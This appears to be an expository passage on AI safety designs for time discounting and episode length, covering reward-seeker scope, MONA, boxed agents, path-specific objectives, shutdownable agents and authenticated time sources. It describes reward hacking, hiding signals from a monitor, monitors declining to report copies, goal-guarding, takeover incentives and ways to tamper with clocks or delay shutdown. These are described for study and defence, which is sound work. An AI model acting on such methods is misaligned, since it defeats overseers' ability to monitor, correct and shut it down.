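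A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a one-step incentivized episode, because the episode's length also depends on how engineers select between learners. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the most successful models add another layer of selection. Carlsmith expects such layers to be much weaker than the main training updates and leaves them out when he estimates the risk of scheming.

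### Which rewards a model might seek

Training may produce a model that wants reward for its own sake. How far ahead such a model plans depends on which rewards it counts, and by 2026 researchers were debating several possibilities:

| Scope | Rewards that count |
|---|---|
| Action | The credit that training gives to the current action |
| Episode | The reward that the current action shares with others |
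| Weights | Rewards for any copy of the same trained model |
| Calendar time | Rewards that arrive within some period, such as the next hour |

A calendar limit can be combined with any of the other three. An objective might cover all copies of the model but only for the next hour, or it might cover a single episode whose reward could arrive years later.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode can be part of one transcript or span several. If trainers ask a model to confess to any cheating and score the confession separately, the confession is a new episode, even though it is in the same conversation as the original task. If trainers score a project that many copies of a model worked on, all their work may belong to one episode. The risk that a model seizes power depends partly on how long it thinks its episode is. It would be very unlikely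 to manage this before being rewarded for one small task, but it might if it regarded its whole deployment as one episode.

A language model may naturally adopt a scope wider than one episode. The text it learns from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and companies train their models to have a consistent character across conversations. The model may therefore think of itself as all the copies that share its weights. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to write instructions for a cheating detector, and it quietly weakened them, although nobody would use the detector on its current episode. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had trained the model to cheat.

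Training can discourage this wider scope if episodes affect each other. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for confessing that it cheated and 0 for hiding it. A model that cares only about the current episode confesses, but one that cares about later episodes may give up the reward and hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. Training would then push it to confess. Similar conflicts could arise when copies of a model work on different parts of the same software, if a copy gets less reward for its own part when it helps another. If episodes never interact, training may not favor either kind of model.

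Even when there is such pressure, it might change the model's behaviour without changing its goal. A model that understood its training could confess for now, in order to protect its wider goal until it could act on it. This is called goal-guarding. The two researchers who set out these arguments in 2026 estimated how likely each outcome is among models that seek reward in the near future:

| Type of reward seeker | Credence |
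|---|---|
| Cares only about the current episode | 55% |
| Cares about later episodes and guards that goal | 25% |
| Cares about later episodes but doesn't guard that goal | 20% |

They favour the narrow scope because they expect some interaction between episodes, think near-future models will be bad at goal-guarding, and consider a model's sense of self easy to change. Changing a model's scope may also take only a small adjustment, since it wants reward either way. On the other hand, developers may unintentionally select for goal-guarding models. A model that cares only about its current episode loses nothing if developers don't deploy it, so it has less reason to hide its aims from them.

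These numbers are tentative judgements, but they add up to a 45 per cent chance that a reward seeker's goals extend beyond the episode, which is high for anyone relying on the episode to limit those goals.

A model that cares about one episode and a model that cares about all its copies may behave identically until those aims conflict, so observing a model in training may not show which kind it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent learned to run to the right because its coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Its behaviour looked the same as coin-seeking until someone moved the coin. The paper proposes measuring reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs. A similar test might compare a model that believes its choice affects only its own reward with one that believes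 its choice affects later copies, though this is an inference from the paper's approach.

Whether a model cares about reward beyond its own episode matters when developers use one copy of it to monitor another. Redwood expects a monitor that cares only about its own episode to report the other copy's misbehaviour, as long as it thinks developers could recognise the misbehaviour and reward the report. A monitor that cared about every copy's reward might not report it.

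Redwood also raises a speculative risk for models that care about only one episode but have no calendar limit. Such a model might expect future AIs to seize power and reward it retroactively for helping them, so it could behave much like a scheming model with long-term goals. By contrast, a model that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to resist an update that changed its goals tomorrow.

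### Replacing future reward with approval

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is an attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to shorten the incentivized episode on purpose. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can consider effects years ahead, but must make the estimate without waiting to see what the action leads to. In Carlsmith's terms, MONA replaces causal sensitivity to the future with a forecast.

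Farquhar and colleagues intend this as a safety measure, because the agent then learns only long-term plans that make sense to the overseer. They prove that, in their model, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

Their first experiment shows the difference. A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and the trainers score the program by whether it passes the model's own tests. The model can cheat by writing tests that are correct but far too easy. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

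| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Later score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training credits to writing the tests | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| What MONA credits to writing the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the real experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and programs that didn't solve the full problem. Models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

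The second experiment involved loan applications. The model first had to rewrite an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. In the training data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used that difference to decide. With MONA it didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing nationality.

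In the third, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results that DeepMind released for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent. After MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

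MONA's success depends on the overseer preferring good plans at least slightly. If the easy tests in the table had also scored 0.9, MONA would have given the model no reason to write thorough ones. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, discussed this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. The researchers told the AI system that scored the tests to check only for correctness, but Lindner thinks it also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, as a person might. He considers this the main reason the model trained with MONA didn't learn to write easy ones.

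Approval can also restore the incentive to influence later steps. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome when a separate, fixed model made the final decision. The trained model learned to convey nationality to that model through its tone, and the cheating returned. Making the overseer a better forecaster could have a similar effect. If a prediction market supplied the approval, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, without anyone pointing out that the designers wouldn't want the signal.

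Filan raises a related objection from Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves its first paragraph after imagining how the rest might go. If the overseer imagines a book that sells well and doesn't realise that it would be propaganda for AI, their approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. MONA doesn't protect against a bad plan that the overseer mistakes for a good one, but it gives the agent no extra reward for bad plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

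The agent doesn't learn good plans of that kind either. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against a champion. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can still usually detect and correct their cheating.

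They also describe a compromise that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and uses approval for everything after that. In the grid world, counting more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely. Counting more steps doesn't always lead to a better choice, though. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one worth −91.

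Heath tested an imperfect trained overseer as the source of approval. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of cheating, and approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath warns that an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might improve performance or increase cheating.

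Redwood suggests using MONA to produce a model that cares only about the credit for its current action. Developers could then set approval to zero for real tasks and give every action the same final reward, so that the model's actions would normally work together. Redwood cautions that MONA might instead produce a mixture of other motives.

### Whether an agent could extend its episode

An agent whose goal is reward in "the current episode" may be able to change what that phrase covers, though it can't change which consequences have already affected its training. The works above don't examine this in detail, so most of what follows is inference.

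Episodes can get longer without any tampering. In June 2026, one AI safety researcher said that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most. In July, OpenAI described models that might act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. If a model was trained on runs of up to a week and learned a goal that covers the current run, that goal might cover a whole month when a run lasts that long. If it instead learned a goal that covers the next seven days, the goal would still cover only seven days in the longer run. Training runs that always ended within a week couldn't have shown its trainers which goal it had learned.

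An agent might also get more of its work scored together. Suppose the company's AI agent from the opening example receives a separate reward for each server repair. If it can combine 200 repairs into one project with a single reward at the end, those repairs become one episode under Redwood's definition. An agent that cared only about the current episode would then have a reason to use the first repair to prepare for the last.

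Trainers could reopen an episode themselves by revising its reward. They might score a model on their best guess at once, then correct the score months later as they learn more. This would make the feedback more accurate, but it would also extend the incentivized episode to the last correction. Suppose the company's agent earns 1 for doing a repair properly this afternoon, and the company can revise that score for a year. If the agent neglects the repair to prepare a takeover, it has a 5 per cent chance of gaining control of the scores within the year and setting this one to 100. Preparing then has an expected score of 5, compared with 1 for the repair, so the agent prepares, even though it cares only about this afternoon's episode. If the company made the score final this evening, preparing would earn the agent nothing.

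Making the score final protects against this only if the agent believes that nobody can reopen the episode. Redwood discusses a monitor that another AI tries to bribe by promising it reward after a takeover. Redwood suggests that developers might delete the records of the monitor's work so that nobody could later train the model on that episode. An AI that took over could still find ways to reward the monitor, though they would take more resources, and an agent might suspect that developers had kept a copy of the records.

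An agent's actions can affect later versions of it after training ends, just as they can after an episode ends. If the developers in Carlsmith's example resumed training in January 2024 using records from the previous year, something the model did in January 2023 could affect an update a year later, and the six-month maximum would no longer hold. If training continued throughout deployment, there would be no fixed maximum. An agent could also affect its successors without an update, by leaving notes in a memory that later copies read. Redwood Research warns that an ambitious goal could spread between copies in this way, even if it first arose by chance in only one of them.

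MONA removes much of the reason to extend an episode, because rewards from later steps don't count towards the current step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on, so the agent could still extend a step with a long-running program, as in the previous section. They advise designers to keep steps safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm, but admit that nobody knows how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

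## Designs that make the time index harder to tamper with

Lengthening a step or an episode helps an agent only if it can use the extra time to change something that affects its score. A designer could remove this benefit by isolating the agent until its score is final.

### A door that ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed myopic agent, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent shows text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door unlocks, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

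The agent maximises the expected sum of the rewards left in the current episode, giving each a weight of 1 and all later rewards a weight of 0. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room, so the agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are settled, so no plan for the outside world can raise them.

This boundary is hard to exploit because it depends on cause and effect instead of a clock. Cohen and colleagues add a time limit so that an episode can't last forever, but they don't discuss tampering with it, so what follows is an inference. If the agent could stop the clock that enforces the limit, it would gain at most the steps it would otherwise have lost. It still couldn't get anything from the outside world while the door was shut. Slowing the clock wouldn't change the weight of any reward, because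 the agent doesn't discount within an episode. The agent does have a motive to keep the operator in the room. If the operator plans to leave after 12 steps of a 20-step episode, the agent could lose as much as 8 in reward, so it might invent reasons for the operator to stay.

The agent also has to believe that the rewards are settled. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might suspect its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into leaving and then starting a process that would eventually change that memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, everything the agent has seen fits both this hypothesis and the one in which rewards are settled. The earlier example of a company that could revise a score for a year had the same weakness.

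Their solution is to favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards. It can use ℓ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce this probability about a thousandfold. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can compute all outside events after the episode ends. A program in which the rewards depend on outside events has to compute those events before it can predict the rewards, which should take more memory.

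The safety theorem relies on two main assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include the truth about its environment and about the human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which the agent's actions affect the current episode's rewards by way of the outside world needs more memory during an episode than the truth does.

Call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on the agent's actions by way of the outside world. The theorem is then

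lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis) = 1

The proof shows that the agent's predictions eventually become accurate and that, if β is small enough, the hypothesis it plans with will very probably end up using no more memory than the true one. By the second assumption, an accurate hypothesis that small must be benign. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would.

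This result is about the long run and doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. For the period before that, there is only an informal argument that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The evidence for the second assumption is also slight. In a comparison of ten standard test environments, agents generally needed wider neural networks for larger environments. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusions and acknowledges that the agent would need far too much computation to be practical.

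The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so Cohen and colleagues design a room to protect it. The operator sits in a glass box inside layers of concrete and near-vacuum, and types by blocking laser beams. The computer is in the concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. If air leaks into the vacuum, sensors erase the computer's memory and set off explosives. A time index in that wall would be very hard to reach. But the company in the opening example couldn't use this design, because its agent has to act on the outside world to run the servers.

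### Leaving out what flows through the clock

An agent that must work near its clock might still have no reason to tamper with it if its objective ignores any value the agent gains through the clock. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes objectives of this kind for parts of the world it calls delicate, where the right reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The paper doesn't discuss clocks, so treating a clock as delicate is an inference from its method.

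With a discounted reward, an action can affect the agent's score by two routes:

Action → size and arrival of the reward → Score

Action → clock readings → discount weight → Score

The earlier analysis of reward tampering found that an agent can have a reason to influence a clock only if the second route exists. A path-specific objective leaves that route in the world but removes its first arrow from the agent's calculation. The agent scores each action as though the clock had behaved as it would have after some default action, such as carrying on with ordinary work. The value of action a is

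U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is the default action and Z(ā) is the series of clock readings that would have followed it. These readings don't depend on a, so no choice of a can improve the score through them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control the delicate part of its environment.

In the earlier example, an ordinary agent can raise the discounted value of a reward of 10 due in 20 days from 1.2 to 8.1 by slowing the clock tenfold. A path-specific agent assumes 20 ticks even if it slows the clock, so the value stays at 1.2.

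The design doesn't correct a clock that is already wrong. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a similar point with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. A path-specific agent that treats the person's position as delicate goes the long way, but if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way. Similarly, if a technician accidentally slowed the clock, a path-specific agent could take the slow readings as its new default and become more patient than its designers intended.

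Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what would have happened by default, and for a clock the choice matters a great deal:

- **Hold the delicate part at its present value.** This suits things that change little, but a clock held at its present value never advances. Every delay would be zero, so a reward a year away would count in full.
- **Use a rule for how it normally changes.** With the rule "one tick a day", the agent discounts by the number of days that will pass according to its own model, much like the objective over modelled time described earlier.
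- **Simulate a trusted way of behaving.** This could also allow for the clock's normal drift and planned maintenance, but it requires a good simulation of the machine.

The second and third methods can also remove the motive to pause. Modelled time alone could not do this for an objective that counts agent steps. Suppose designers treat the step count as delicate and set the default at one step a day. If the agent sleeps for 18 of the 20 days, its objective counts 20 steps anyway, so the reward is still worth 1.2.

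However, designers have to block each route separately. An agent that can't gain by tampering with the clock might still get the reward logged early, or hand the job to another agent whose steps don't count. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a real environment into parts. They add that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects that travel along one route and not another, so designers would need a simulation or further assumptions.

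Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommendation service, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Similarly, an agent might reboot a server for good reasons and stop its clock for an hour. A path-specific agent would also have no incentive to repair the clock, since the benefit of repairing it would come through the clock too. Designers could give the agent a second clock for its work and treat only the discounting clock as delicate.

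### Indifference to how long a run lasts

An agent may also want to affect how long it runs, since it usually can't collect reward after people shut it down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible history of the agent from start to shutdown. If two trajectories both last 50 steps, the agent can prefer the one in which it collects more coins. If one lasts 50 steps and the other 100, it has no preference between them, however many coins each contains.

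Preference here is defined purely by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two options will choose whichever one gets a small bonus, but Thornley's agent keeps choosing at random between a short history and a long one even after a large bonus is added to one of them.

Outside simple tests, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it shuts down, but its actions can make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Thornley proves that these preferences, together with some other conditions, make an agent ignore the probabilities of different shutdown times when it compares its options. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die, and who might still invest for the future but wouldn't pay for protection.

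These agents might also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely, and working makes it 1 per cent likely. If the agent avoids an early shutdown, it earns a further $100 whether it worked or stole. For any given shutdown time, stealing earns $1 more than working, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it, because it won't resist. They could also correct a faulty discount, as Armstrong's remedy for time travel requires.

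To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent attempts the same small task many times in a row and can't tell one attempt from another. Its reward for an attempt is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × C/M

Here i is the number of the attempt, N is how many earlier attempts had the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. C is the value of the coins collected, M is the most the agent could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction (i − 1)/k is how many times each length would have come up so far if the agent had divided its attempts equally. The formula therefore reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more often than this and increases it for lengths chosen less often.

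For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first four attempts were three long ones and one short one. On the fifth attempt, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.9 for another long one and by about 1.11 for a short one. Alternating would earn more reward, but the agent doesn't know which attempt it is on. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability, then collects as many coins as possible at that length. Despite its name, DReST doesn't discount for delay. A separate factor of 0.95 per step does that, which encourages the agents to collect coins sooner.

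In their main example, an agent on a small grid has four steps to collect coins, but can press a button that gives it four more. Agents trained with DReST learned to choose randomly between the two lengths and to collect coins effectively at both. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In October 2026, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reported a new version of the language model experiments, because the order of the options had partly caused the earlier results. The table shows how evenly agents chose between lengths. An equal split between two lengths scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.72, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

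| Agent | Ordinary training | DReST training |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent trained with PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent trained with A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 |

PPO and A2C are two standard training methods. The grid agents trained with DReST also did 11 to 17 per cent better at collecting what was available on new grids, and the language models nearly always chose the better work. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that these measures compare an agent only with what it could have achieved in the episode length it chose. In one prompt, a model can produce an analysis that scores 5 before an early shutdown or one that scores 9 before a late shutdown, and both count as fully useful.

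Another test asked whether the language models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one scenario, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, which would leave it with work that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with work that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether the shutdown is early or late, so Thornley's agent should refuse. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DReST reduced the share of answers in which the models made this kind of trade by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points in a test where the benefit was small. This is encouraging, but the models were only answering questions about written scenarios.

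### What counts as length

The length of a trajectory on the grid is a number of moves, while in the prompts it is a stated figure, such as 60,000 "timesteps", that the model cannot measure or change. Thornley counts the timesteps until the agent receives a particular shutdown signal. For a deployed agent, someone has to decide which physical process a timestep refers to, and the agent may be able to influence that process. The papers don't examine this, so the examples here are inferences.

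Suppose an agent has no preference between histories of different lengths, and length is measured in agent steps. The company plans to shut the agent down after 30 days, during which it would take one step a day. The agent could instead delay the shutdown until day 60 and take a step every other day. Both histories last 30 steps, so the agent can still prefer one of them. If it wants paperclips and controls a factory that makes one a day without supervision, it gets 30 paperclips in the first history and 60 in the second. It would therefore give up almost 30 paperclips to delay its shutdown.

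If length means a clock reading, slowing the clock creates the same loophole. A clock running at a tenth of its proper speed would record a 300-day run as 30 days. Defining length as calendar time closes the loophole, provided the agent can't affect how anyone measures it. The agent could still run faster and do more in 30 days, but a delay until day 60 would change the run's length.

An agent may tamper with its discount even if the length of its history is measured securely. If shutdown always comes on day 30, the agent's history is the same length whether or not it slows its discount clock, so it can still gain by slowing the clock.

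Thornley and colleagues also mention an alternative in which a timer makes the agent want to shut down after a set period. They doubt that any period would be both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. This design would also depend heavily on whatever measured the period.

### Messages that prove the time

If an agent gets the time from outside, cryptography can make the signal hard to forge. A time server can attach a digital signature to each message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Changing the date in a signed message makes the signature invalid. But an attacker can save a message today and present it again next week, when the signature will still be valid.

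A public randomness beacon gives similar evidence. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) says a beacon should publish fresh random values at regular intervals, and that nobody should be able to predict or manipulate them. A message that contains this morning's value must have been written after the beacon released it. The evidence fails if a compromised beacon draws its values in advance and leaks them.

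A verifiable delay function shows that someone has done a certain amount of computation. *RANDGENER* (2023) lists three properties. The function takes T steps that must be done in order, so extra processors don't help much. Each input has only one valid output, and anyone can check that output quickly. One common method is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by N, and repeat this T times. *SoK* (2022) describes it in a survey of beacon designs. With N = 55 and a starting value of 3, the results are 9, 26, 16 and 36. Each squaring needs the previous result. Real systems use a far larger N and add a proof so checkers don't have to repeat the work. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) also requires that nobody can narrow the output down to a few candidates before doing the work.

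If the input is a beacon's latest value, a correct output shows that at least T squarings have taken place since that value was released. How long they took depends on the hardware. At a million squarings a second, 86.4 billion take a day, but a machine ten times as fast finishes in 2.4 hours. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) warns that these delays vary dramatically between types of hardware. In the *RANDGENER* system, participants who hold a secret value can skip the delay.

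These methods can show that it is at least a certain time, but not that it isn't much later. For discounting, a lower limit on the time is usually less useful than an upper one, because an agent waiting for a reward wants less time to seem to have passed. It can achieve this without forging anything, by presenting old messages, ignoring newer beacon values and leaving the squarings undone. Authentication stops the agent from claiming that a date has arrived early, but that claim would help it only if it wanted to get past a penalty or deadline sooner.

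### Old messages and pauses

A machine usually guards against old messages by sending the server a fresh random number, which the server signs together with the time. The reply can't be older than the request, so the present is between the signed time and the signed time plus the time elapsed since the request. The machine needs a local clock to measure that elapsed time.

That clock can fail if the machine is paused. Suppose an operator suspends the machine for a century just after the reply arrives, and the local clock stops too. When the machine resumes, by the local clock only a second has passed since the request, so the old reply looks fresh. Restoring a backup made at that moment has the same effect. The machine could ask again, but another pause could always come between receiving the new reply and using it, and only the local clock measures that gap.

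A fresh reply could still help the agent that distrusted its step counter and so didn't press the button, which carries a penalty after step 1,000. A signed message giving the step as 20 wouldn't reassure the agent, because the message could be old. A signed answer to a question the agent had just asked might reduce the chance that it was past step 1,000 from 15 to 2 per cent, with the remaining 2 per cent allowing for a stolen key or a long pause. Pressing would then be worth 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8, so the agent would press.

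In that case, the agent wants to know the true time, as does an agent that books deliveries or one whose discount represents its chance of survival. Such agents have reason to compare the times reported by several servers, reject old messages and ask again after a pause. Authentication protects them from outsiders who want to deceive them.

An agent that gains from a false time reading is itself the attacker. If it administers the machine that checks the signatures on time messages, it can supply old messages or replace the checking program with one that accepts anything. A stronger signature doesn't prevent this, because the agent controls the check.

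The company could move the check to a system its agent can't control, such as an outside log that records the dates when each job starts and each reward arrives. The agent then couldn't turn a 20-day delay into a 2-day one by changing either date, although it might get the same result by secretly starting work on day 0 and registering the job on day 18. Signatures protect the log's messages on the way to the company, but the log itself, which now serves as the objective's clock, is safe only because the agent can't reach it.

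### The designs compared

Designers could combine several of these methods. For example, a path-specific objective could take its default readings from an outside log that also defines the length of a run. The entries below that concern time are inferences, except for the sealed room's protection against outside ambitions and the results on shutdown.

| Design | What fixes the time | Tampering it blocks | What remains open |
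|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed myopic agent | The steps of an episode and the door that ends it | Stretching an episode to benefit from outside events | Tampering with the computer; work that requires acting outside the room |
| Path-specific objective | The clock readings that would have followed a default action | Slowing or resetting the clock; pausing, if the step count is also delicate | Accidents, clocks that are already wrong and routes that designers overlook |
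| Same-length preferences | Timesteps until the shutdown signal | Paying to change how many timesteps pass before shutdown | Changing what a timestep measures; tampering with the discount before shutdown |
| Signed time server | The server's clock | Forged dates | Old messages; pauses after a reply |
| Randomness beacon | The release time of each value | Claiming that a future release has already happened | Old values; values drawn in advance |
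| Verifiable delay function | Computation steps done in sequence | Claiming more sequential work than has taken place | Faster hardware, secret shortcuts and pauses |
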